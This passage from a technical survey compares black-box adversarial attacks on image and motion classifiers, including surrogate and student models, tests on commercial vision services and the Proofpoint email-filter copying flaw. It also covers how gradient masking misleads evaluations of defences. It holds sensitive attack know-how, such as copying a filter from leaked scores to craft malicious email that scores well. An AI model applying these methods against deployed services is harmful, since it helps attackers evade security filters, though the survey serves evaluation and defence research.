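The closeness of the final motion to the original is a better measure of BASAR than success rate, because the Boundary Attack, from which BASAR takes its first two steps, also succeeds 100% of the time. The researchers therefore compare the two attacks by average distance between joint positions.

| Dataset and target | BASAR, untargeted | Boundary Attack, untargeted | BASAR, targeted | Boundary Attack, targeted |
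|---|---|---|---|---|
| HDM05, ST-GCN | 0.13 | 1.44 | 4.97 | 8.83 |
| HDM05, MS-G3D | 0.76 | 1.17 | 4.34 | 7.93 |
| HDM05, SGN | 11.53 | 13.35 | 16.31 | 15.40 |
| NTU, ST-GCN | 0.08 | 1.04 | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| NTU, MS-G3D | 0.08 | 1.24 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| NTU, SGN | 0.28 | 0.22 | 1.28 | 0.42 |

BASAR stays closer to the original motion than the Boundary Attack in eight of the twelve cases. It also distorts the skeleton much less. In one test, the Boundary Attack changed bone lengths by more than 900% on average. But the distances vary widely. Untargeted attacks on HDM05 had a 100% success rate against both SGN and ST-GCN, but needed changes almost 90 times as large for SGN.

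Volunteers were shown altered HDM05 motions and asked which label described each one best. They chose the original action 88.13% of the time for ST-GCN and 67.47% for SGN. They did not recognise the original action in roughly a third of the SGN motions, so it is doubtful whether those motions are adversarial examples.

The paper gives no distances for the student attack, so its few successes may have been closer to the originals than BASAR's, or further away. BASAR could also make far more queries. Its targeted attack ran for up to 3,000 rounds per motion, with at least three queries per round, while the student attack queries the target only to label its training series.

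### Combining a surrogate with queries

An attacker who has both a surrogate and some queries can use them together. *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior* (2019) starts with a method that estimates the target's gradient by measuring its slope along random directions and combining the results. The paper's hybrid, P-RGF, tilts those directions towards the surrogate's gradient. It first uses a few queries to estimate how well the surrogate's gradient aligns with the target's, then sets the strength of the tilt accordingly. The surrogate is a ready-made network trained independently on the same data.

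A simplified version shows how much such a prior can save. Suppose the target is linear with n inputs, and the surrogate's gradient has a cosine of α with the target's. The attacker measures the slope along the surrogate's gradient and along k random directions at right angles to it. The cosine between the combined estimate and the true gradient is then about

$$\sqrt{\alpha^2 + (1-\alpha^2)\,\frac{k}{n-1}}$$

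For a small colour image with n = 3,072 and a surrogate with α = 0.3, measuring 50 directions, including the surrogate's, gives a cosine of 0.32. Measuring 50 random directions without the surrogate gives 0.13. The advantage shrinks as the target cosine rises. Reaching 0.5 takes 541 measurements with the surrogate and 768 without, while reaching 0.9 takes about 2,430 with it and 2,490 without. A surrogate is therefore most valuable to an attacker with few queries per image. Even a mediocre one is worth including, because a useless direction wastes only one measurement.

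*Back in Black* (2021), a comparison of black-box attacks, reports that P-RGF succeeded more often and with fewer queries than competing methods on most networks. The original paper averages its query counts over successful attacks only, a common practice that can penalise the better method. Suppose one attack fools the target on 50 easy images with 100 queries each. A second attack needs 80 queries on each of those images and also fools the target on 30 hard ones with 1,000 queries each. The second attack averages 425 queries to the first attack's 100, although it does better on every image.

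A simpler hybrid starts the query search from the student's altered image. If that image already fools the target, the attacker stops. Otherwise, a method like ZOO can continue from the failed image, because it needs only a slope to follow. A method like BASAR has to start from an example the target already misclassifies, so it can use only the student's examples that transferred. These are usually much closer to the original than a random motion from another class.

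A hybrid can recover inputs that the student attack missed because its direction was wrong. In the linear example with a budget of 0.5 and a cosine of 0.3, the direct attack fooled the target on 50% of inputs and the student attack on 15%. Given enough queries, the hybrid corrects the direction and fools the target on another 35%. It can't fool the target on the other half of the inputs, because their distance from the boundary exceeds the budget. With real networks, the hybrid's starting point may also lead the search to a different peak of the loss, so it could fool the target on some inputs that a search from the original image would miss.

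An overall success rate doesn't distinguish these cases. Researchers could list the inputs on which the surrogate's examples failed and report how many of them the hybrid attack succeeded on. They should also run the query attack alone on the same list with the same number of queries, because it would succeed on some of those inputs without the surrogate.

### Conditions for a fair comparison

For a fair comparison, the student should be trained on the same kind of target output that the other attack uses, such as probabilities. If the target returns only labels, methods like ZOO that need probabilities can't run as published and should be left out. A ready-made surrogate should be reported in a separate row, because its results show what an attacker can do before querying the target.

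Queries are harder to equalise, because a student attack needs them only to train the student, while a query attack needs new ones for every image. If training takes Q queries and the query attack needs q per image, the student attack uses fewer in total once the attacker has more than Q/q images. For a student trained on 4,800 queries and a query attack that needs 196 per image, this happens at the 25th image. For a data-free student trained on 20 million queries, like the label-only one of Zhou and colleagues, and a query attack that uses 8,000 per image, it takes more than 2,500 images. Researchers should therefore state how many images the attacker wants to alter, and show success across a range of total query counts rather than at a single one.

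Both attacks also need the same limit on the size of the change. This is simple for FGSM and PGD. For an attack that minimises distance, such as Carlini-Wagner or BASAR, researchers can apply the limit afterwards by counting only the examples within it. If such an attack succeeds on all 100 inputs but stays within the limit on only 60, its comparable success rate is 60%. Repeating the count at several limits would show whether the student attack is competitive at any of them.

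For targeted attacks, both methods should aim at the same labels on the same inputs, and the results should include a blind attack's success rate. That rate is at most one in nine when an attack tries every wrong class in a ten-class problem, and lower with more classes. The target should classify all the inputs correctly, and the student should not have trained on any of them. Random noise of the same size should be a standard control, because a large perturbation budget can otherwise make any surrogate look effective.

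A student also needs tuning. On CIFAR-10, the success of Zhou and colleagues' attacks varied widely when only the student's architecture changed. If researchers refine their own method for months but run the student from a public tutorial, their comparison partly measures the difference in effort. A reasonable remedy is to try several architectures, query sets and gradient attacks on separate inputs, then run the best combination once on the test inputs. Any queries used in this search count towards the student's total. Reporting how often the examples fool the student would show whether the attack failed on the student or in transferring to the target.

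An untuned student is the right baseline if a paper claims only that its method beats the published recipe at its default settings. That result doesn't show that the method beats student attacks in general.

Overall success rates don't show whether two attacks fool the target on the same inputs, so the attacks need to be compared input by input and class by class. Suppose a query attack fools a target on 60 of 100 inputs and a student attack fools it on 30. If all 30 are among the 60, the student attack adds no coverage. If 20 of the 30 are inputs that the query attack missed, the two attacks together cover 80, and the weaker attack has revealed a gap in the stronger one's coverage.

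## Tests on deployed commercial classifiers

Researchers can check why an attack failed if they built the target themselves, but with a commercial service they see only the answers, and the provider may change the model at any time. Some tests attack a classifier that the service built from the researchers' training data, and others attack a finished classifier that the provider sells to everyone. The highest success rates come from classifiers that the researchers trained themselves.

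### Digits on MetaMind, Amazon and Google

*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* describes an attack on a classifier trained by MetaMind's automated neural network training service. The researchers uploaded 50,000 MNIST training digits and 36 hours later had a classifier with 94.97% accuracy, which returned only labels and did not disclose its architecture. They trained two surrogate models on those labels with Jacobian-based augmentation, then used FGSM with ε = 0.3 to alter all 10,000 MNIST test images.

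MetaMind misclassified 84.24% of the digits altered using a student seeded with 150 MNIST test images. The other student was seeded with 100 digits that the researchers drew on a laptop trackpad. It was less accurate (67.00% against 81.20%), but MetaMind still misclassified 78.72% of the digits altered using it. The attack therefore did not need seed images from the target's own dataset.

An earlier version of the paper, *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Deep Learning Systems using Adversarial Examples* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016), reports that the 84.24% result took 6,400 queries. This is consistent with the student trained from trackpad digits, since doubling 100 images six times gives 6,400, while doubling 150 images six times gives 9,600.

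The researchers also trained MNIST classifiers on services run by Amazon and Google. Amazon's classifier reached 92.17% accuracy and Google's about 92%. Amazon's service returned probabilities, but the researchers used only the labels. They started each student's training set with 100 test images and again attacked all 10,000 test images with ε = 0.3. The table shows the percentage of altered digits that each service misclassified.

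| Queries | Amazon, neural-network student | Amazon, logistic regression | Google, neural-network student | Google, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.44 | 96.19 | 84.50 | 88.94 |
| 6,400 | 96.78 | 96.43 | 97.17 | 92.05 |
| 2,000, alternating step and reservoir | 95.68 | 95.83 | 91.57 | 97.72 |

The best-known figures, 96.19% and 88.94%, come from logistic-regression students trained with only 800 queries. The researchers call Google's model somewhat more robust based on these figures, but the table doesn't support a firm ranking because Google's rate is lower in four of the six comparisons and higher in the other two.

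These percentages include digits that the services misclassified before the attack, but this has little effect. Even if all of those digits were still misclassified after the attack, the success rates on digits originally classified correctly would be about 83% for MetaMind, 96% for Amazon and 88% for Google.

The services hid their models, so the tests show that an attacker needn't know the target's architecture. The targets were easy in most other ways. The researchers chose the training data, so they knew the task, the ten possible labels and the image format, and most of their seed images came from the same dataset. The classifiers were also weak, with Amazon's and Google's each making roughly 800 errors on the unaltered test set, several times as many as Hinton's small network. According to Amazon's documentation, its model was a logistic regression, the same kind as the student that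 did best with 800 queries.

The attack was also allowed to make large changes to the images, and the paper doesn't compare FGSM with random noise of the same size. As ε grew, MetaMind labelled most altered digits 4 or 8. At ε = 0.25, it labelled 89% of the altered 3s as 8. This suggests that large changes tend to produce those two labels whatever the original digit was. An altered 8 that is still labelled 8 counts as a failure, so the attack may have succeeded less often on 4s and 8s than on other digits.

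### Four finished vision services

Success rates were much lower when Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, attacked finished image classifiers from Google, Amazon, Baidu and Alibaba. They used ready-made surrogates trained on public photographs. They applied 180 combinations of surrogate, training method and attack, with nine attacks in all, to 200 photographs from ten ImageNet classes, producing 36,000 altered images. Most attacks could change each pixel by up to 0.1, or about 25 of 255 brightness levels, enough to leave faint visible noise in some images.

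Deciding what counted as an error was difficult because these services return several labels at once, from much larger vocabularies than the surrogate's ten classes. Amazon's service labelled one picture of a baseball "sports" with 91.7% confidence, "sphere" with 86.7% and "baseball" with 78.9%. Mao and colleagues therefore listed the acceptable labels for each class on each service and ignored any label with confidence below 50% for Google and Amazon or 10% for Baidu and Alibaba.

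An altered image counts as misclassified if the service returns no acceptable label. It counts as matched if the service returns the surrogate's wrong label, even when a correct label is also present. Both rates are percentages of all altered images sent.

| Service | Misclassified, average of settings | Misclassified, FGSM (estimate) | Misclassified, random signs | Matched, average of settings |
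|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud Vision | 23.2 | 30 | 39.1 | 10.0 |
| Baidu Cloud | 19.3 | 26 | 36.7 | 2.9 |
| AWS Rekognition (Amazon) | 7.1 | 14 | 16.5 | 3.8 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 6.4 | 14 | 25.4 | 9.7 |

The averages cover the ResNet surrogates. The FGSM column contains estimates from the paper's regression, which adds a fixed amount per attack to each service's average.

The same regression puts DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest change that fools a classifier, at about 18% on Google and 14% on Baidu but only 1% to 2% on the other two. Google and Baidu may therefore have failed on many of these photographs before any attack. Mao and colleagues describe the services' accuracies on unaltered images as similar, so Google and Baidu may instead have often given the correct label with confidence barely above the threshold. In either case, the gap between services is a poor measure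 of how well perturbations transferred, and the researchers advise against using their figures to rank the services.

In the random-sign test, Mao and colleagues moved every pixel up or down by 0.1 at random, trying up to 1,000 patterns per image until one fooled the surrogate. This method uses no gradient, but its images beat the FGSM estimate on all four services. The researchers conclude that the Euclidean size of a change matters more than its largest change to any pixel. The result also suggests that much of FGSM's success here came from the size of the change rather than the direction of the surrogate's gradient. The comparison is imperfect because images on which random noise can fool the surrogate are probably easier to attack than average.

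A second task, labelling portraits as male or female, has results reported by class, which is rare. Google's service didn't offer this task. Baidu mislabelled 11.7% of altered portraits of men and 6.9% of those of women, while Alibaba mislabelled 4.9% and 8.2%. The attack seems to have worked better on portraits of men at Baidu and on portraits of women at Alibaba, though some of the difference could come from errors that the services make on unaltered portraits.

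### Laboratory findings that did not carry over

The laboratory finding that single-step attacks beat their iterative versions held up well. On the object task, FGSM caused about seven percentage points more errors than PGD. Attacks that minimise the size of the change to the input did worst.

Demontis and colleagues had found that simple surrogates work better, but the tests on commercial services gave this less support. On the object task, ResNets with 18, 34 and 50 layers did about equally well against the services. Among VGG networks, the 16-layer version beat those with 11, 13 and 19 layers by about eight points. Mao and colleagues conclude that an intermediate depth is best, but the 13- and 19-layer networks did no better than the 11-layer one, so the 16-layer network's advantage may be due to chance. The results also conflict only partly with the earlier work, because Demontis and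 colleagues mostly varied the penalty on large weights, not the number of layers.

No single surrogate architecture was consistently best, although an earlier laboratory comparison by Su and colleagues found that images made on VGG networks transferred best. More accurate surrogates didn't reliably produce better attacks. Pretraining on all of ImageNet raised the surrogates' accuracy by about five points, but the error rate their images caused on the services fell by 1.8 points, while the match rate rose by 2.0 points.

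In the Carlini-Wagner attack, κ sets how far the wrong class's logit must lead the others. Researchers often raise it to improve transfer, as Chen and colleagues did with their student model. Against Amazon's service, raising κ from 60 to 200 on one surrogate cut the number of usable examples by about a quarter without improving their success rate. The wrong class's lead in probability predicted success better than its lead in logits. This makes sense because rescaling the logits changes the lead in logits but not the decision boundary.

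Mao and colleagues also present their match rates as evidence against Liu and colleagues' finding that targeted examples almost never transfer. This is less convincing, because the target was whichever wrong label the surrogate gave, and the service only had to include it somewhere in its answer. Interpreting a match rate of 3% or 10% would require knowing how often the service returns the same label for the unaltered photograph.

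Many of these differences have very small p-values, but the 648 rates in the main regression all come from the same 200 photographs. Testing more surrogates on the same photographs makes their averages more precise, but can't show whether the pattern would hold for other images or for the thousands of other objects these services recognise.

### Copying commercial image services

Mao and colleagues never trained on the services' answers, so their low rates don't show how well a student model would do. *CloudLeak* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2020) tested the copying step on services from Microsoft, Face++, IBM, Google and Clarifai. The tasks were recognising traffic signs, flowers, faces and emotions, and flagging offensive images. Microsoft, IBM and Google let customers train their own classifiers, while Face++ and Clarifai supplied finished ones.

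Each student starts as a public network, such as VGG-19 or ResNet-50, pretrained on other images. The attacker then retrains part of it on the service's answers. For queries, the attacker uses the student to make adversarial images that are meant to lie close to the target's decision boundary, where an answer should be most informative.

Yu and colleagues report using about 3,000 queries, compared with about 7,000 for the older Jacobian-based method and between 66,000 and 111,000 for three other methods. This is not a controlled comparison, because the copied models ranged from about 45,000 to 200 million parameters. Still, the result appears to weaken Chen and colleagues' reason for skipping ImageNet, which was that students of large networks need too many queries.

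Yu and colleagues report student models that performed about as well as the services they copied, but that result doesn't show how well attacks on those students would transfer. It would be useful to repeat Mao's test with such students, using the same photographs and scoring rules. Comparing the results with those from ready-made surrogates would measure how much querying a live target improves attacks on it.

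### Snapshots of changing services

A live service is a realistic target, but a test on one may be impossible to repeat. Amazon has stated that Rekognition continues to learn from new data, so the service may change between the queries used to train a student model and the final attack. If a second team gets a different result, they can't tell whether the difference comes from the student model or the service. Resending the unaltered images with each batch would at least reveal large changes in the service.

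The samples are also small. Each setting in Mao's study has 200 images per service, so a measured rate of 7% means 14 images, and the true rate could plausibly be from 4% to 11%. FGSM's estimated 14% on Amazon's service is about three successes among the 20 photographs in each class, too few to find a coverage gap. The digit tests used far more images, but each rate seems to come from a single student, and the logistic-regression student's rate against Google varied by almost nine points depending on how it was trained.

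Mao and colleagues' success rates are also a poor guide to what attacks can do in 2026, because all nine of their attacks date from 2018 or earlier. OPS did far better in Wang and colleagues' benchmark, with a smaller budget and a single surrogate. Part of that gap may come from scoring, since the benchmark counts any wrong label as a success, while Mao and colleagues accepted some broader labels as correct, such as "sports" for a baseball. Under their scoring, confusing two similar objects may not count as an error. The services may also have improved.

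### The Proofpoint email filter

The CVE list, the public catalogue of security flaws, includes one case of copying a commercial classifier. The flaw affected Proofpoint Email Protection, a filter that businesses use to block malicious email, in versions up to 8 September 2019. According to *CVE-2019-20634 Detail*, in the US National Vulnerability Database, the filter's scores appeared in email headers, the technical lines attached to each message. An attacker could collect these scores, train a copy of the classifier on them, and use the copy to learn how to write malicious emails that score well.

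The entry is good evidence that the product exposed its scores and that this made copying possible. OpenCVE's *CVE-2019-20634* cites a public code repository, slides from the 2019 DerbyCon security conference and two advisories from Proofpoint itself. MITRE's *CVE-2019-20634* and the databases of national agencies carry an identical description, so these are copies of one report rather than independent confirmations.

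None of them states how well the attack worked. The description doesn't report the copy's fidelity, the number of emails collected, or the share of malicious emails that reached an inbox. An email with a better score can still fall on the wrong side of the filter's threshold and not be delivered. The description also doesn't specify whether the attacker would compute gradients on the copy or just look for wording that it scores well.

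The severity ratings don't measure how often the attack succeeds. INCIBE's *CVE-2019-20634* (2020), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists 3.7 out of 10 (low) under version 3 of the standard scoring system and 4.3 (medium) under version 2. CERT.hr's *CVE-2019-20634* (2020), from its Croatian counterpart, lists a partial loss of confidentiality and no effect on integrity or availability, so the rating reflects the leaked information rather than the emails that got through. Measuring a success rate would require a stated set of emails that the filter had blocked, and a comparison with the same emails reworded without using the copy.

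## What a surrogate attack reveals about a defence

People who test their own defence have the target's real gradients, so they don't need a surrogate. Many run a surrogate attack anyway, because a direct attack can fail even when the defence isn't robust. Someone with full access can do everything an outsider can, so a well-run direct attack should do at least as well as a surrogate attack. If it does worse, it has missed adversarial examples.

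### Gradient masking

The usual cause is gradient masking, in which a model's gradient is zero, missing or misleading, but small changes to its inputs still fool it. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), the report on a contest at the NIPS 2017 conference, describes masking as breaking the attacker's optimiser without moving the decision boundary much.

Suppose a classifier labels a one-pixel image "light" if its brightness x is above 0.5 and "dark" otherwise. In an undefended student, the logit for "light" leads the logit for "dark" by m = 10(x − 0.5). In the target the lead is a hundred times larger, m = 1000(x − 0.5), so both models have their boundary at 0.5. An untargeted attack on a light image follows the slope of the loss:

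$$\frac{dL}{dx} = -\,p_{\text{dark}}\,\frac{dm}{dx}$$

| At x = 0.7 | Student | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Lead of "light" | 2 | 200 |
| Probability of "dark" | 0.12 | about 10<sup>−87</sup> |
| Slope of the loss, in 32-bit arithmetic | −1.2 | 0 |

32-bit arithmetic cannot store positive numbers smaller than about 10<sup>−45</sup>, so it rounds the target's slope to zero and direct FGSM returns the image unchanged. With a budget of 0.25, FGSM on the student darkens the pixel to 0.45, which the target labels "dark" with high confidence.

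A better direct attack also works. If the attacker divides the target's logits by 100 before the softmax, the slope becomes −1.2, the same as the student's. The attacker can also lower the loss for the label "dark", which has a slope of p<sub>light</sub> · dm/dx, or about 1,000, because the target is almost certain of "light".

### Defensive distillation

Defensive distillation saturates a network in the same way. The defender trains a teacher at a high temperature T, labels the training images with the teacher's softened probabilities, and trains a second network of the same shape on those labels at the same temperature. Training divides the second network's logits by T, so the network learns to make them about T times larger. The defender then runs it at T = 1, without the division. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* reports that the absolute values of the logits summed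 to an average of 482 in a network distilled at T = 100 and 5.8 in an ordinary one.

Defensive distillation looked strong at first. On MNIST, an attack that changes a few pixels succeeded 91% of the time at temperature T = 1, 24% at T = 5 and 0.5% at T = 100. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (2016) reported that the defence also stopped FGSM.

*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* tested FGSM on MNIST targets distilled at temperatures of 5, 10 and 100. Distillation withstood the direct attack, but FGSM run on a student trained on the target's labels succeeded at every temperature. The researchers hypothesise that the student still had usable gradients because it was trained without the high temperature. Later direct attacks fit this explanation.

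The first of these came in July 2016, when Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by T and made two smaller changes to the few-pixel attack. At T = 100, its targeted success rate rose from 0.45% to 96.4%. The modified attack, which they had tuned for distilled networks, succeeded 86% of the time on an undistilled one. The Carlini-Wagner attack, which works on logits, then reached 100%.

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* concludes that distillation adds almost no robustness. That is fair for MNIST, where distillation raised the average Euclidean change needed to fool the network from 1.76 to 2.2. On CIFAR-10 the average rose from 0.33 to 0.60, a sizeable relative increase, although the changes remained small. In the paper's MNIST transfer test, adversarial examples transferred between two ordinary networks nearly 100% of the time once κ, the required lead of the wrong class's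 logit, reached 20, but transferring to a distilled network at that rate took κ = 40. An evaluator who stopped at 20 would have overestimated the defence.

*Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* argues that distillation is highly effective against untargeted attacks but can't stop even simple targeted ones, for the reason given in the one-pixel example. The claim about untargeted attacks holds only for those that follow the masked gradient. An attacker who would accept any wrong label can still run a targeted attack or use a student model. How the gradient is calculated also matters, because some earlier targeted attacks failed when rounding turned their gradients to zero.

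*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) showed that defensive distillation did not significantly increase robustness to the Boundary Attack, which needs neither gradients nor a surrogate model. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) acknowledged that the original defence masks gradients, and tested a revised version against attacks from both undefended and defended surrogates.

### Adversarial training and its ensemble version

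Adversarial training adds adversarial images with their correct labels to the training data. It is meant to move the decision boundary away from the data, but it can mask the gradient instead. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* trained MNIST targets on FGSM images and then attacked them with FGSM, both directly and through a student.

| ε in training | ε in attack | Direct success, % | Student success, % |
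|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.3 | 10.12 | 38.54 |
| 0.15 | 0.4 | 43.29 | 71.25 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.91 | 1.31 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 29.56 | 10.30 |

In the first two rows, the direct attack missed many images on which the target was vulnerable. In the last row, the student attack found only about a third as many errors as the direct attack, although its images fooled the student 99.48% of the time. The paper concludes that training at ε = 0.3 prevents the student attack. But both attacks take a single step, so even the last row is weak evidence of robustness.

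Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) explain in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* how single-step training goes wrong. The network can lower its training loss either by resisting the attack or by distorting its own gradient so that the attack produces harmless images. They found the second outcome in the ImageNet classifier Inception v3 at a perturbation budget of 16/256. Its error rate was 22.0% on ordinary images, 26.6% under a direct single-step attack and 36.3% on images made to fool the related network Inception v4.

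The defended network's gradient was larger on average than an ordinary Inception v3's (0.17 against 0.10), but it pointed in poor directions because the loss curved sharply near each image. When the attacker took a small random step before the gradient step, within the same total budget, the error rate rose to 64.8%, far above the rate for the transferred images that had first revealed the problem.

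Ensemble adversarial training takes some of its training examples from other, fixed networks, so the network being trained can't weaken those examples by changing its own gradient. The table shows error rates in percent for Inception v3. The last column gives the worst result among attacks made with networks that weren't used in training.

| Training | Ordinary images | Direct single step | Worst transferred attack |
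|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 22.0 | 69.6 | 51.2 |
| Adversarial | 22.0 | 26.6 | 40.8 |
| Ensemble, two fixed networks | 23.6 | 30.0 | 34.0 |
| Ensemble, three fixed networks | 24.2 | 43.3 | 33.4 |

Ensemble training made transferred attacks less effective, but direct attacks with a random first step or several steps worked about as well as before. An evaluator who tried only transferred images would have thought these networks much more robust than they were. Tramèr and colleagues intended the defence for attackers without direct access. All their surrogates were ready-made, and they acknowledge that an attacker who queries the target might do better.

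A defence's accuracy against the worst surrogate attack matters as well as its average. In the NIPS contest, the winning defence averaged 95.3% accuracy over all the submitted attacks, but its accuracy fell to 11.8% against the most effective one.

### Evaluation advice

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) found that seven of nine defences from that year's ICLR conference relied on masked gradients. All nine claimed to withstand direct attacks but had no formal proof. The paper's attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partially.

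Some of the seven defences used a step with no usable gradient. The researchers ran each image forward through the real defence and replaced that step with a smooth approximation only when computing the gradient. This attack cut accuracy to 9% on one defence and 0% on another. Using the approximation in both directions, which amounts to a surrogate attack, was completely ineffective on the first and many times weaker on the second.

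They list five warning signs of masking:

- Black-box attacks do better than direct ones.
- Single-step attacks do better than iterative ones.
- Random search finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger budget doesn't raise the success rate.
- An unlimited budget doesn't bring success to 100%.

Other researchers began treating the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, object that masking can occur without these signs, particularly in defences that add random noise to a network. Athalye and colleagues had also warned that their list might be incomplete.

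In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue that evaluators should focus on attacks designed specifically against the defence and assume the attacker knows how it works, since existing attacks at default settings may fail for superficial reasons. They also point out that robustness to white-box attacks implies robustness to black-box ones, but not the reverse. A surrogate attack can therefore serve as a check on the direct attack but can't replace it.

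The more recent paper *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* warns that testing only with undefended surrogates can understate the loss of accuracy by a factor of up to 3.73.

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* recommends stricter transfer tests and also uses a surrogate where direct gradients are hard to get. Purifiers, which clean an image before classification, may be random, non-differentiable or too large to compute gradients through. Adversarial images made using one diffusion purifier as the surrogate defeated a range of other purifiers 80.4% of the time on average, with a perturbation budget of only 4/255. However, the surrogate and the target used the same classifier behind the purifier, and a real attacker might not have access to that classifier.

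### Interpreting the results

A surrogate attack that beats a direct one is good evidence that the direct attack missed something, if both had the same budget, inputs and scoring rules. It doesn't prove that the defence masks its gradients, because the direct attack may have used too few steps, an unsuitable loss or faulty code. Evaluators can rerun the direct attack with more steps and random restarts, or start it from the surrogate's successful examples, and see whether the gap closes.

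Overall success rates can hide gradient masking on part of the data. Tramèr and colleagues took 500 images that their masked network classified correctly and searched for 100 different changes to each, all closely aligned with the gradient, that would fool it. At budgets of 10/256 and above, they found none for about 80% of the images and at least 90 for most of the others. A direct attack could therefore work well on some images and fail on others for lack of a useful gradient. Its overall success rate might still be higher than a surrogate attack's, so evaluators should check each image that only the surrogate attack fooled.

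Failed transfer is harder to interpret because the result depends so much on the surrogate. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) compared surrogates that differed in their random starting weights and found noticeably different transfer rates across 100 targets. In *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023), a surrogate's smoothness and the similarity of its gradients to the target's both correlated strongly with success. A distilled surrogate may also fail because it had too few queries or didn't cover all of the target's classes.

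*Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) suggests that high accuracy under direct attack and fair accuracy under black-box attack indicate a mixture of masking and real robustness. But the fair accuracy could also come from a weak surrogate. A useful control is to train an undefended version of the target and attack it with a student built in the same way. If the student attack fools the undefended version on 80% of images and the defended one on 10%, the method works and the defence has made some difference, though it could have made the target harder to copy rather than harder to fool. If the attack fails on both, the test provides almost no evidence about the defence.

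An evaluator can also measure how well the surrogate's gradients align with the target's. Demontis and colleagues note that this is very fast because it doesn't require running an attack. But gradient masking makes the measurement unreliable. In the one-pixel case, the target's gradient is zero, so the angle between the gradients is undefined, even though the student's adversarial example transfers to the target.

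### Choosing surrogates by similarity

Because testing every possible surrogate is infeasible, Cox and Bunzel (2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, recommend using some surrogates that represent inputs much as the target does and some that don't. They expect similar surrogates to share more of the target's weaknesses, and hope dissimilar ones will reveal different weaknesses.

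They measure similarity with centered kernel alignment (CKA). The evaluator runs the same n inputs through both networks and records the activations, the numbers that a chosen layer produces. For each network, the evaluator then builds an n × n table of how alike the activations are for every pair of inputs. After centring both tables so that their rows and columns average zero, CKA compares them:

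$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\langle \tilde K, \tilde L\rangle}{\|\tilde K\|\,\|\tilde L\|}$$

Here K̃ and L̃ are the centred tables, and the numerator is the sum of the products of their matching entries. The score runs from 0 to 1 and is high when both networks treat the same pairs of inputs as alike, even if their individual neurons are quite different.

Cox and Bunzel suggest using more than two surrogates, with at least one scoring 0.55 or above and at least one 0.35 or below. They base these thresholds on earlier work in which most convolutional networks scored between 0.32 and 0.57 against one another. Both thresholds are near the ends of that range, so an evaluator may struggle to find surrogates that qualify.

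CKA has one advantage over gradient alignment. In its common linear form, multiplying all of a network's activations by 100 doesn't change the score, so the saturated target and its student in the one-pixel example score 1. But the two models in the two-pixel example also score 1, because their activations are identical on every natural image, even though attacks don't transfer between them. Measuring CKA on perturbed images too might detect the difference.

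The proposal also doesn't guarantee varied surrogates. Its formal rule compares each surrogate only with the target, so two low-scoring surrogates could be nearly identical to each other. The proposal doesn't require a defended surrogate either, although defended surrogates work much better against defended targets. It covers only transferred attacks, so an evaluator would still need direct and query attacks.

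Cox and Bunzel have argued for the method but not validated it. They cite earlier work linking CKA to transfer success, but they report no experiment with mixed sets of surrogates. They propose estimating the overall risk by regression without specifying the model or its inputs. Their claim that the method gives organisations accurate risk estimates and regulatory compliance therefore has no direct support. A basic test would take the inputs vulnerable to a strong direct attack and count how many are found by a mixed set of surrogates, and by equally large sets of random and high-similarity surrogates.
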